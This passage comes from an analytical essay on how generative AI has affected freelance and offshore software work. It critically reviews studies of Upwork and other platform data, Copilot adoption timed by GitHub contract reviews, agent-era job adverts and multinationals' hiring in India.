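Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that researchers can follow freelance hiring almost as it happens because the jobs usually have clear deliverables and freelancers often finish several in a month. Clients also tend to buy single tasks, such as fixing a piece of code, that need little knowledge of their business. *AI's first substitution*, an article by the expense-management software company Ramp, gives this as one reason to expect AI to affect freelancers first. In Garicano's terms, clients have already separated these tasks from the rest of the job.

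Freelancers in poorer countries sell much of this work to clients in richer ones. According to *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), clients in the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada posted about half of the English-language jobs priced in dollars on Freelancer.com in 2019, while most of the workers lived in the Global South. Coding, design and writing were the skills most in demand.

Freelance platforms are useful to researchers because their jobs are short and self-contained. Long maintenance contracts are different, and clients may keep them even if they stop buying one-week jobs.

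### A third fewer contracts

The most direct evidence on offshoring comes from *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026), a set of conference slides. It uses records from January 2022 to December 2024 from a platform with workers in more than 100 countries and clients ranging from small firms to Airbus and IBM. On this platform, 91% of transactions cross a border. The records include which of more than 2,700 skills each contract required.

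Betai and Chen asked a GPT model to rate each skill from 0 to 1 on how well generative AI could do the work compared with a person, with minimal human help. They asked 100 times and averaged the answers to get a score for AI exposure, which measures how much of a job or skill AI could do, not how much it has replaced. Programming scored 0.93, web development 0.90 and soldering 0.29.

Asking an AI model what AI can do is cheap and covers every skill, but some of the scores look odd. For example, Cobol scored 0.28, just below feng shui. The model probably marked down old technologies because they are obscure, not because AI can't handle them.

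Betai and Chen compared how demand for skills with high and low scores changed after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. This method, difference-in-differences, estimates an effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. The results below are for developing countries, where the effects were concentrated.

| Measure | Coefficient | Log change at mean exposure (0.65) | Percentage change | Change given in the slides |
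|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | −0.608 | −0.395 | −33% | −34% |
| Clients | −0.601 | −0.391 | −32% | −34% |
| Active workers | −0.612 | −0.398 | −33% | −35% |
| Total value | −0.820 | −0.533 | −41% | −43% and −53% |

The slides give two different figures for the fall in value because the coefficients measure changes in natural logarithms. Betai and Chen multiply the coefficient by 0.65 to get the effect on a skill of average exposure, which is −0.533 for value. A small change in a logarithm is close to the percentage change, so −0.05 means a fall of about 5%. This approximation is inaccurate for large changes, and the exact change in value is e^(−0.533) − 1, or −41%.

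The 53% in the slides is therefore a log change written as a percentage. The 43% is correctly converted but uses a slightly higher mean exposure. A mean of about 0.69 would produce both the 43% and the 34% fall in contracts, so the difference may come from inconsistent rounding of the mean in the slides. The fall in value was between 41% and 43%.

These percentages compare a skill of average exposure with a hypothetical skill that AI can't do at all, so they don't show how far contracts fell from one year to the next. If demand for the unaffected skill had grown by 10%, contracts for the average skill would have fallen by about 27%. Applying the same formula to programming's score gives a fall of 43%. But Betai and Chen give no separate estimate for software, and this figure assumes that programming responds to exposure as translation or proofreading does.

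The estimate would also be misleading if something else reduced demand for the exposed skills at the same time. Technology companies began cutting costs in 2022 after a hiring boom during the pandemic, which probably reduced demand for programming more than for soldering. But the true fall could also be larger than the estimate, because the analysis uses the logarithm of the number of contracts, and zero has no logarithm. A skill whose clients disappeared completely would therefore drop out of the data. The analysis has 90,045 observations, each covering one skill in one week, which works out at fewer than 600 skills in an average week. The other skills presumably had no contracts that week.

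### Did the work come home?

Betai and Chen found no effect on freelancers in developed countries. Those with the same skills should have lost contracts too if AI had only replaced tasks, regardless of where the person doing them lived, and should have gained contracts if the work had moved to them.

The result fits the earlier cost formula, in which clients stop outsourcing small one-off jobs because their own staff can do them with AI. These jobs would then not go to freelancers in rich countries either. But most workers on the platform live in developing countries, so an effect on the few who live elsewhere would be hard to detect. Rich-country freelancers may also do different work under the same skill label, such as designing an online shop while someone abroad fills in its product pages.

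By the coordination argument, AI should help freelancers abroad because it makes them easier to work with. *Levelling the playing field* (Wong, 2025) reports on a study in Singapore that found generative AI helps freelancers who are not native English speakers compete with those who are. This supports part of the argument. But a freelancer in Dhaka may now win a larger share of the jobs clients post while clients post far fewer of them. On the platform Betai and Chen studied, the loss of jobs was clearly the larger effect.

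### Programming compared with writing

Freelance writing and translation work declined in every study that measured it, but the results for programming depend on which jobs researchers compared it with and how they grouped it.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, compared job posts on a large platform before and after ChatGPT. Within eight months, posts for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to jobs that need manual skills. In their breakdown by type of work, reported in The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*, writing fell by 30%, software, app and web development by 21%, and engineering by 10%. Demand fell most in the kinds of work where Google searches suggested that people knew ChatGPT could do the job. Software and web development also accounted for 82% of the 903 posts that asked for ChatGPT skills.

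Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, found a better result for programmers. They grouped more than three million job posts from January 2021 to September 2023 into 116 narrow types of work. They used GPT-4o and their own judgement to decide whether ChatGPT could replace each type, help with it or make no difference. Posts for the 12 replaceable types, such as writing and translation, fell by 25% relative to the unaffected ones. Most of the fall was in jobs lasting one to three weeks.

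Overall demand for the 59 types of work that AI was expected to help with, which included programming, did not change significantly. Demand for machine learning rose by 24% and demand for AI chatbots nearly tripled, while some other types declined. Job posts for novices fell across the group. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that companies' own junior staff had become more productive with AI and so needed less outside help.

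Part of the disagreement comes from how broadly the studies define their categories. Demirci and colleagues group software, apps and websites together, so their figure combines a fall in routine work with a rise in AI projects. They also compare software with manual work, while Teutloff's study compares it with work unaffected by AI. If demand for manual work grew faster than demand for that unaffected work, software would look worse in Demirci's study. For the first months after ChatGPT's release, the evidence is consistent with anything from no overall loss of software posts to a loss of about a fifth.

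The number of posts also doesn't measure competition between freelancers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that programming suffered less than text work, but that some freelancers who used to bid for text jobs switched to bidding for programming jobs. ChatGPT made that switch easier. A programmer could therefore win less work even if clients posted as many jobs as before.

Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, found that freelancers in the most affected occupations lost jobs and earnings. Their results for ChatGPT are mainly about writing. The firmest conclusions in *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a research review co-written by two members of Teutloff's team, are also mainly about writing. It reports that demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50%.

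*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand for workers in the most exposed category, translation, fell by 7% relative to categories with no exposure. The gap reached 9.6% in the last four quarters, so the effect was still growing more than three years after the release. These figures are for translation, so they don't settle how programmers fared.

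But Siddiq and Zhang took their exposure scores from earlier research on occupations, which counts a task as exposed if access to a language model alone would at least halve the time it takes. Software developers scored 0.053, web developers 0.308 and translators 0.8, whereas Betai and Chen's model gave software engineering 0.94. Siddiq and Zhang's comparison therefore puts most programmers almost in the unaffected group, and their method would predict a fall of only 0.5% for software developers whatever happened to them.

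| Study | Data end | Writing and translation | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | 2023 | Writing posts down 30% | Posts for software, apps and websites down 21% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | September 2023 | Replaceable work, mostly text, down 25% | No overall change in the group that includes programming, but large rises in AI work |
| Betai and Chen | December 2024 | About 42% fewer contracts, implied by the exposure score for writing | About 43% fewer contracts, implied by the score for programming |
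| Siddiq and Zhang | March 2026 | Demand for translators down 7% | Falls of 0.5% to 3%, implied by low exposure scores |

Siddiq and Zhang's 7% understates the loss of contracts and isn't comparable with Betai and Chen's 34%. More than half of Siddiq and Zhang's observations are quarters in which a freelancer had no contracts, so they add one to each count before taking the logarithm. For someone with one contract a quarter, a 7% fall in "contracts plus one" is a 14% fall in contracts. They also include only people whose profiles were still on Upwork in March 2026, which leaves out anyone who gave up and closed their account.

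None of these studies can separate programming from other work in the period since agents became able to write whole programs. Programming is classified as highly exposed in the data that stop at the end of 2024 and as barely exposed in the data that reach 2026.

### Who kept the work, and at what price

Betai and Chen also followed individual freelancers. At mean exposure, each won 37% fewer contracts, but the average contract was worth 41% more. Together, these changes imply that earnings fell about 11%, which Betai and Chen couldn't distinguish from no change. These figures describe people who kept working on the platform, while the number of active workers fell by about a third.

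The rise in contract value is hard to reconcile with the totals. Total value fell by 41% and the number of contracts by 33%, so the average contract lost about 13% of its value. The difference may arise because the totals give every skill equal weight, however many people use it, while the other figures follow individual workers. Or the freelancers who stayed may have taken the bigger jobs and left smaller ones for the rest. The 41% fall is not a forecast of what a programmer joining the platform would earn.

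The second explanation would fit the rise in concentration. In skills exposed to AI, the top 1% of workers' share of jobs and earnings rose by 17 to 20 percentage points. Workers who faced falling demand usually moved into closely related skills that were often even more exposed to AI. Few learned to build or use AI systems, but those who did gained the most.

Two other studies point to losses for good freelancers. In one, by Hui and colleagues, each additional 1% of past earnings was associated with a further 0.5% fall in job opportunities and 1.7% fall in monthly income, according to the INFORMS press release *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*. Taken literally, these figures imply that a freelancer who had earned 60% more than another would lose all their income, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

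Siddiq and Zhang measured the same thing by using freelancers' profiles to predict how many contracts each would win. After ChatGPT, education, experience and reviews together became 7.8% less important in the most exposed category, relative to unexposed ones, and price became 1.1% more important. In the final year, the advantage of workers with strong profiles shrank by a further 10% in exposed work, and demand shifted towards cheaper workers by about 8%. They call this commoditisation, meaning clients treat workers as interchangeable and choose by price.

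They tested these last two results by assigning the exposure scores to categories at random 2,000 times. In 17% of the trials, the advantage of strong profiles fell by at least as much as it did with the real scores. In 12%, the shift towards cheaper workers was at least as large as the real one. Neither result is convincing alone, but the two appeared together in only 0.5% of the trials.

These findings are compatible with Betai and Chen's, which concern the top 1% of freelancers, who have long records of successful projects, while Siddiq and Zhang compared the better half of freelancers with the other half. AI may have let ordinary programmers do the work of good ones, while clients with difficult projects still competed for the few freelancers they fully trusted. This would be good news for most offshore freelancers, who compete more on price than on reputation, if the number of jobs weren't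 falling.

### What companies spent on AI instead

The studies so far use the timing and the type of work to infer that clients replaced freelancers with AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) examines clients' own spending, using payments that companies made through Ramp from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. It covers payments to seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, and two AI suppliers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stevens is Ramp's director of applied sciences.

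The share of companies' total spending that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share that went to AI suppliers rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies that paid for freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

To see whether the same companies cut freelance spending and bought more AI, Stevens grouped them by the share of their spending that went to freelance marketplaces in 2022. Compared with the group that had relied on freelancers least, the group that had relied on them most cut the marketplaces' share of its spending by about 15 percentage points and raised the AI suppliers' share by 0.8 points. He estimates that these companies spent $0.03 more on AI for every $1 less they spent on freelancers. For the second most reliant group, the estimate was $0.30, but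 it was statistically significant only in the last quarter of the data.

The $0.03 figure is less precise than it looks, because dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05, and Stevens's claim that AI is 20 to 25 times cheaper implies $0.04 to $0.05. The more serious problems concern what the ratio measures.

The decline had probably started before ChatGPT. Stevens reports that companies in the top group spent significantly more on marketplaces at the end of 2021 than in the first half of 2022, though he notes that the later drop was much larger and lasted. His grouping method would also produce some decline without AI, because a company that hired freelancers for one big project in the spring of 2022 would be placed in the top group and then spend less once the project was finished.

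The ratio also leaves out most of the cost of using AI. In the earlier example of a ten-hour task, the AI cost $20 and two hours of checking at home cost $200. Stevens can see the $20 but not the $200, because the checker is on the company's payroll. He acknowledges he can't observe the cost of running AI systems or of hiring engineers to build them. He also leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta because he couldn't separate their AI products from everything else they sell. The ratio could also be wrong in the other direction, since some of the spending on OpenAI and Anthropic had nothing to do with work that freelancers used to do.

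Ramp sells software that helps companies control their spending, so it benefits from reports of large savings. Its customers may also be keener on new software than the average company. Still, Ramp has no obvious reason to exaggerate the study's strongest finding, the fall in payments to Upwork. The data cover freelancers of every kind and don't show where they live, so we can't tell how much of the lost money would have gone to programmers abroad.

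### Which software jobs clients still post

The newest data come from Upwork. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares each category's share of Upwork job posts in the first half of 2026 with its share a year earlier. Three of the six researchers work for OpenAI, which sells a possible replacement for freelancers, and three work for Upwork, which earns money when clients hire freelancers. Both companies benefit if readers conclude that AI changes freelance work without destroying it.

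Web development lost 1.98 percentage points of all posts, the largest fall in any category. Mobile development gained 2.27 points, the largest rise.

| Category | Change in share of Upwork posts (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Mobile development | +2.27 |
| Software testing | +0.58 |
| Scripts and utilities | −0.35 |
| Web and mobile design | −0.68 |
| Web development | −1.98 |

The changes in the table almost cancel out, leaving a net loss of 0.16 points. Clients seem to have changed which software work they buy from freelancers without turning away from software in particular. The losses fit what AI does best, since small scripts and ordinary websites are easy to describe and quick to check. The gain in testing is more surprising, because AI can also write tests. It may come from clients who build programs with AI and then want a person to find the faults.

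A category's share can rise while its number of posts falls. Mobile development went from about 5.5% to 7.8% of Upwork posts, so the number of mobile posts grew unless Upwork's total fell by more than 29%. Chin and colleagues don't publish the total, but they report that content-writing posts fell at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025, so the total was also falling.

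They also tested whether the activities people do most in ChatGPT were the ones that lost share on Upwork. In 43 of 63 categories, heavy ChatGPT use went with a loss of share or light use with a gain. But they sampled only individual consumer accounts, where web development made up 0.46% of conversations. The sample largely excludes companies that build websites with coding agents, so it offers little evidence about why web development declined.

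Clients who wanted work that needed AI skills or tools, or that involved improving AI's output, offered fixed budgets about 52% higher than other clients in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. The extra money therefore mostly pays for bigger projects, and a programmer who moves into AI work is unlikely to get a much higher hourly rate. The comparison can't show that AI made the projects bigger, because clients with large projects may be more interested in AI.

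### What freelancers report

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) reports on interviews that a former freelancer conducted with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, nine of them software developers, between May and August 2025. Twenty-one of the 30 used generative AI in their work, sixteen thought it was replacing freelance work, and thirteen were in both groups. Among the developers, five used it, five thought it was replacing work, and four were in both groups.

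A student who builds websites told Hasan that she no longer writes 40% of her code herself. Most of those who saw AI replacing people thought it would replace someone else, such as beginners, people who don't update their skills or workers in another field. One web developer said AI was very bad for graphic designers and content writers, but he thought web work was still in high demand. Web development lost share on Upwork over the following year, which suggests he was too optimistic.

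Hasan calls the freelancers' position an "adoption bind". They use AI to keep up, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so the work looks easier and its price falls. One freelancer described an informal agreement not to design logos for less than five dollars, which collapsed as prices fell to between one and three dollars. He blamed inexperienced competitors first and AI second. Another said that clients who offered less would tell her, "I can do this with AI, too," a threat that worked whether or not they could.

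None of the nine developers described falling prices, so Hasan's evidence on price comes from design, marketing and writing. The sample is also small and young. Of the 30 interviewees, 25 were students, and Hasan found them all through personal networks and Facebook groups. The interviews can show how AI might push prices down, but not how often it does.

Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that clients now do routine work with AI and hire freelancers to correct it, for less than they used to pay for original work. The argument draws partly on interviews that are still under way. The best-documented case is translation, where clients have long paid less for correcting a machine's draft than for translating from scratch, although correcting fluent mistakes can be harder. Rajpal expects the same in software, because AI-generated code can contain security flaws that take more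 experience to find than the code took to write. The paper gives no figures for what freelancers earn from correcting code, so its claim about lower pay in software is a prediction.

One of Hasan's developers said that clients often build 60% to 70% of a program with AI, get stuck, and then need a fairly senior developer to finish it. In 2021 a beginner could have won the easy part of that project and learnt from it, but now the client does that part before posting the job.

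## Do firms that adopt AI coding tools hire fewer programmers, and where?

A company that employs its own programmers can't react to AI as quickly as a client on Upwork, because its legal and security teams have to approve new tools and its engineers know systems that a newcomer would need months to learn. But the company can easily stop hiring, and it can stop sooner in one country than in another.

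Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, give the best evidence so far. They followed 5,414 multinationals from January 2021 to June 2025, which together employ 45 million people, including about 38% of America's programmers. They studied GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers that went on sale to companies in January 2023. Microsoft owns GitHub, and Dillon works for Microsoft Research. Microsoft gains if customers believe that Copilot saves labour, though it has less reason to welcome the finding that adopters hire fewer beginners.

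### Why comparing adopters with other companies misleads

Raymond and Dillon show that simply comparing companies that bought Copilot with companies that didn't can give contradictory answers about AI's effect on jobs. After ChatGPT's release, technical hiring at companies that eventually bought Copilot fell by about 10% relative to the others, but their technical workforce grew by about 7% relative to the others. Taken alone, the first result would suggest that AI destroys jobs, and the second that it creates them.

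Both results come from the boom of 2021, when the companies that later bought Copilot hired much faster than others. Their hiring then had further to fall, and most of the people they had hired stayed. The slump in technical hiring also began in March 2022, ten months before companies could buy Copilot.

### An experiment made by the purchasing calendar

All the companies in the study already used GitHub to store and check their code, and they reviewed their GitHub contracts about once a year. Copilot needed approval from the legal, security and purchasing staff who took part in these reviews, so a company with a review in February 2023 could buy it more easily than one with a review in November. GitHub had fixed the review dates before it sold Copilot to companies, so the dates were presumably unrelated to how many programmers a company planned to hire.

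Raymond and Dillon compared hiring at companies that had reached their first review after the launch with hiring in the same month at companies that had not. They again used difference-in-differences, repeating the comparison as each group of companies reached its review. Twelve months after a review, a company was 19.3 percentage points more likely to have bought Copilot than it would have been without a review, and its monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower.

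The 7.6% fall in hiring is an average over all the companies that had reached a review. Some of them would have bought Copilot by then anyway, and others still hadn't bought it, so the review didn't change whether they had it. If a review affects hiring only by bringing forward the purchase of Copilot, the whole fall came from the remaining fifth of companies, whose hiring must have fallen by roughly five times the average.

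Raymond and Dillon do this division in logarithms. The monthly figures give −0.079 ÷ 0.193 = −0.41, a fall of about 34%. Their headline figure of 29% comes from quarterly data, which show a slightly smaller fall after a review and a slightly larger rise in adoption. The quarterly calculation is −0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.34, and e^(−0.34) − 1 is −29%. With a 29% fall, a company that used to hire 55 technical workers a quarter would hire 39.

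The 29% fall is a best guess, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from a 61% fall to a 9% rise. The unscaled monthly fall of 7.6% is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the quarterly fall isn't.

The method also depends on reviews affecting hiring only through Copilot. If companies set budgets when they review software contracts, hiring might fall after a review because of the new budget. But Raymond and Dillon found no fall in the hiring of accountants, which a general hiring freeze would have reduced. Companies with early reviews were larger on average, because GitHub's salespeople had signed up the biggest customers early in the year. Allowing for different trends by size and industry barely changed the results.

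Raymond and Dillon's third check provides only limited evidence. They repeated the analysis as if each review had happened a year earlier, before companies could buy Copilot, and found no significant effect on hiring. But they could follow companies for only two quarters after the false date, and the fall in hiring after the real reviews was still growing in the third and fourth quarters. After two quarters, hiring was about 3% lower in the test with false dates and 5% lower in the real one, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

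### Fewer juniors, the same number of seniors

The table converts the study's main quarterly estimates into percentages. They apply four quarters after a review.

| New hires | Change after a review | Implied effect of adopting Copilot | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical staff | −7% | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | −10% | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −3% | −15% | −56% to +64% |
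| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +5% | +24% | −22% to +122% |

Every interval in the last column includes zero, though the one for juniors only just does, so their 40% fall is uncertain too. The estimate for experienced engineers shows no detectable fall, but it is too imprecise to rule one out.

The evidence comparing kinds of work is much stronger. Raymond and Dillon had an AI model read LinkedIn job descriptions from before Copilot's launch and estimate what share of each role was coding. The estimates were 47% for software engineers, 36% for application developers, 33% for data engineers and 22% for quality-assurance engineers, who test software. Infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems and design engineers ranged from 5% to 19%.

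Junior hiring fell in all four roles with the most coding and rose in all four with the least, although most of the individual estimates are imprecise. Experienced hiring did not follow this pattern. Overall, junior hiring fell by about 20% more in the coding-heavy roles than in the others, relative to experienced hiring in the same roles. That gap is nearly four times its standard error, a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. A general hiring freeze can't easily explain the gap, because the comparison is between jobs in the same companies.

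Hiring fell for juniors in coding-heavy roles, but not for juniors in every technical role or for everyone who writes code. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adopting Copilot lowers the share of junior technical hires going into coding-heavy roles from 72% to 52%. This fits Garicano's theory of weak and strong bundles, since a junior's coding is easier to separate from the rest of the project than an experienced engineer's.

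The experienced people companies hired were better qualified. They had finished their first degree 1.3 years earlier on average, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. Companies also hired about 13% fewer experienced software engineers from outside, while the number they moved into these jobs from within didn't change significantly. Both changes would make it harder for a programmer who has lost an outsourced job to get hired at these companies.

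Raymond and Dillon found that the number of people leaving was 2.9% higher twelve months after a review, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their data rule out a rise of more than about 12%. If the whole change came from companies that adopted because of the reviews, however, the quarterly estimate implies 17% more departures at those companies, with an interval from 28% fewer to 89% more. The data therefore show no wave of layoffs but can't exclude a moderate rise in departures.

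Total technical staff also barely changed. The average company had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6% fall in hiring means 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2% of technical staff. Hiring can drop sharply for a long time before headcount changes much, and in the meantime the drop mostly affects people who have not yet been hired.

### How much of the hiring slump came from Copilot

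Technical hiring at these companies fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024, from 55.3 to 39.2 people per company per quarter. Raymond and Dillon estimated Copilot's share of that fall in three ways, each with a different assumption about whose hiring the tool changed.

| Assumption | Hires lost per company per quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every company cut hiring by the average amount seen after a review | 1.7 | 10% |
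| Only companies that adopted because of a review cut hiring | 3.1 | 19% |
| Every company that had Copilot cut hiring as much as those companies did | 8.1 | 51% |

The 19% estimate leaves out companies that would have bought Copilot without a review, although they probably changed their hiring too. The 51% estimate includes them, on the assumption that they reacted the same way as companies that bought because of a review. Companies eager to buy early may have used Copilot to start more projects and so made smaller cuts, or they may have reorganised faster and made larger ones. The true effect could therefore be smaller or larger than 51%.

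None of the three accounts for people rejected by one company but hired by another. Even at 51%, about half of the slump has other causes. Among companies that never bought Copilot during the study, the monthly hiring rate also fell by a third, from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon mention higher interest rates, a correction after overhiring in the pandemic, and a change in the tax treatment of software development.

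### From assistants to agents

Copilot in those years was much weaker than today's agents, which can write whole programs. It suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed and answered questions in a chat window. The company versions of Claude Code and Cursor, which are built around agents, appeared in August and October 2025, after the data end. If an assistant that couldn't complete a task by itself already reduced the hiring of juniors, agents could plausibly reduce it further or affect more senior engineers.

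Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, looked at the months after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025. They used records from OpenRouter, which gives customers access to hundreds of AI models. Agents' share of the text that models processed there rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

The economists didn't know which companies used agents, so they inferred it from share prices, counting a company as exposed if its shares tended to rise in weeks when the use of agents grew quickly. They then matched 1,784 listed companies to 34.8 million American job adverts. Companies one standard deviation more exposed before the release had 4.7% lower growth in adverts over the following six months. Before the release, the trend in adverts had not differed between more and less exposed companies.

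The fall again came from less senior jobs. Growth in adverts was 4.5% lower for non-senior positions and 4.9% lower for jobs asking for under six years of experience, with no significant change for senior positions. Advertised pay didn't fall.

This is weaker evidence than the contract reviews. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to gain from agents, which may differ from what the company has bought. The result also covers every occupation, and in a related analysis the largest effect was in the health industry, so Borri and colleagues can't show that companies were replacing programmers in particular. The result still suggests that the shift away from beginners continued when the tools improved.

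### The dispute over when the decline began

Three other studies look for AI's effect in job adverts across the American economy. They use the same database, from the company Lightcast, but disagree about what happened to occupations in which AI can do much of the work.

| Study | Adverts in exposed occupations | Juniors compared with seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and Yu (2025), in *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* | Down 12% on average, from 6% in the first year after ChatGPT to 18% in the third | Larger falls for jobs asking for little experience (20%) |
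| Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* | Down 8.6% after ChatGPT | A gap opened in 2021–22 and didn't change when ChatGPT appeared |
| Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) | Began falling before 2022, with no extra break afterwards | No clear gap |

Liu and colleagues, writing for the World Bank, compared occupations that are similarly exposed to AI but differ in whether AI would replace or help the worker. The effect they estimated tripled in three years, as one would expect if AI were the cause, since the models improved and more companies adopted them. New York Fed economists, writing in Liberty Street Economics, instead found that the gap between exposed and other occupations stopped growing after 2023. They measured exposure by how people actually use Anthropic's models and counted an occupation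 as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.2 out of 1.

Cerina and colleagues compared adverts in the same city, industry and month, and concluded that ChatGPT reduced the number of adverts in occupations exposed to AI. But they dispute the common claim that it hit juniors harder. Junior adverts had been falling behind senior ones since the recovery from Covid, and the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which jobs people could do from home. Companies that learnt to manage remote staff in 2021 may have become less willing to train beginners, or may have hired them abroad.

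Raymond and Dillon's results help to explain the disagreement about juniors. They also found no gap between juniors and experienced staff when they pooled all technical roles, and one appeared only when they separated coding-heavy roles from the rest. An average over every occupation exposed to AI could easily hide a fall that affects mainly juniors who code. Their method also avoids the remote-work problem, because it compares companies hiring for the same roles at the same time, with only the review dates differing.

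*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used American administrative records, which count actual jobs, and found that employment of early-career workers fell by 12% over ten quarters in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI. Hiring of people aged 22 to 24 dropped immediately after ChatGPT appeared. Few companies could have reorganised their work around a new chatbot within weeks, so the speed of the drop suggests that other causes, probably including the end of the hiring boom, contributed to the decline.

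Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) followed 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 companies. They treated a company as an adopter once it advertised for someone to integrate generative AI, and found that junior employment at adopters then fell sharply relative to other companies. However, adopters differ from other companies before they adopt, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one Raymond and Dillon rejected.

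A fall in one occupation need not mean a smaller workforce. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) found that AI reduced demand for the most exposed occupations, but that companies adopting it grew and hired more people elsewhere, so the overall effect on jobs was modest. This growth does not help a supplier that sells only the exposed work.

### Job adverts in 186 countries

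Almost all of this evidence is American. Faezeh Khosravi and Elaine Liu, economists at Georgia State University, studied 77.8 million job adverts posted in 186 countries between 2021 and mid-2025. Their main conclusion, in a March 2026 working paper, is that companies changed what they hired for more than how many people they hired. The most exposed employers advertised fewer routine jobs and more that call for communication and judgement.

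That summary comes from *Inside the AI Revolution*, an article by LinkUp, the company that supplied the adverts data. The article also reports that in advanced economies the chance that an exposed company posted any vacancy in a quarter fell by more than 10 percentage points after ChatGPT. This is a large fall, which makes the contrast between what companies hire for and how much they hire less clear than it sounds. In these countries, hiring volume fell before the mix of jobs changed. The article gives no result for developing countries, which would be more useful for judging what happens to offshore work.

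LinkUp's own charts suggest a late collapse in entry-level jobs. American listings that it tags as entry-level stood above 60,000 in early 2022, recovered to the mid-50,000s in 2024 and fell below 20,000 by early 2026. Most of the fall came after 2024, so the end of the 2021 boom is not a convincing cause. But these listings are under 1% of the seven to eight million that LinkUp tracks, because few employers use the label, and they cover every kind of work, not just programming.

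Job listings that mention forward-deployed engineers rose from about 300 in 2023 to more than 5,000 in early 2026. These engineers have a new job, working inside a client's business to fit AI to its data and systems. The work resembles integration and requirements gathering, the two tasks where AI has the weakest record. Suppliers have usually done such work at the client's office, and 5,000 listings would replace very few of the junior jobs that have been lost.

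### Did hiring move to India?

Raymond and Dillon tested whether AI moves programming abroad or brings it home by comparing companies' hiring in India with hiring in their home countries. In 2021 and 2022, about 58% of the companies in their sample employed at least one technical worker in India. The comparison covered the 4,509 companies that employed anyone there.

| Technical hiring four quarters after a review | Change (log points) | Standard error | Range compatible with the data |
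|---|---|---|---|
| In India | −0.060 | 0.189 | −35% to +36% |
| In the company's home country | −0.029 | 0.054 | −13% to +8% |

The best estimates are that hiring fell by about 6% in India and 3% at home, but the Indian range is too wide to tell whether hiring slowed more there. Raymond and Dillon can't rule out that Copilot reduced Indian hiring by a third or raised it by a third. The table shows changes in hiring after a review. Scaling them up to estimate the effect on companies that adopted Copilot because of a review would make both ranges wider.

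The evidence is limited because the companies hired technical staff in India in only 27.5% of the quarters studied, compared with 87% at home. The comparison also combines all technical roles, so it can't show whether Indian juniors who write code to a specification lost more than American juniors doing the same work, which is what we would need to know to distinguish between the theories.

A larger gap in the evidence is that the data, which come mostly from LinkedIn profiles, count people under the company they work for. If a bank used Copilot to do its own testing and ended a contract with the Indian IT company TCS, the bank's hiring in India wouldn't change, because the testers were never its employees. Companies tend to keep harder work in their own Indian offices and buy routine work from suppliers, so a study of the multinationals' own staff probably misses the offshore jobs that AI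 threatens most. Those losses would show up at the Indian IT companies.

### Multinationals' own offices abroad

Staff numbers show a clearer movement abroad, though it started long before AI coding tools. *American Companies Are Offshoring High-Paying, Remote-Friendly Jobs* (2025), by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs and two academic economists, uses online profiles to count the employees of American multinationals. Between 2019 and 2024, their staff grew by 32% abroad and 16.7% in the United States. The share working abroad rose from about 27% in 2017 to just over 30%.

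Most of the jobs that grew fastest abroad were technical. Abroad, these companies increased their number of software engineers by 77.6%, web developers by 72.7% and information-security staff by 62.1%. Their total workforce grew by 62.6% in India and 78.5% in Pakistan, compared with 28% in Germany and 24% in Britain.

Remote work explains the pattern better than AI does. In roles that suit remote work, employment grew by 49% abroad and 34% in America. In other roles, both grew by 29%. A fall in the cost of managing people at a distance would produce this difference, as in Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's trade-in-tasks model. Employment abroad also grew about 13 percentage points faster for every 10% by which foreign salaries were lower than American ones for the same role.

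The share of staff abroad grew steadily until early 2022 and more slowly from mid-2022. If AI assistants were making offshore programmers easier to work with, growth should have sped up after 2023. The general hiring slump may have hidden such an effect, but there is no sign in these numbers that AI has so far sent more work abroad. Revelio Labs also notes that some of the staff abroad serve local customers, so not all of the growth replaced American jobs.

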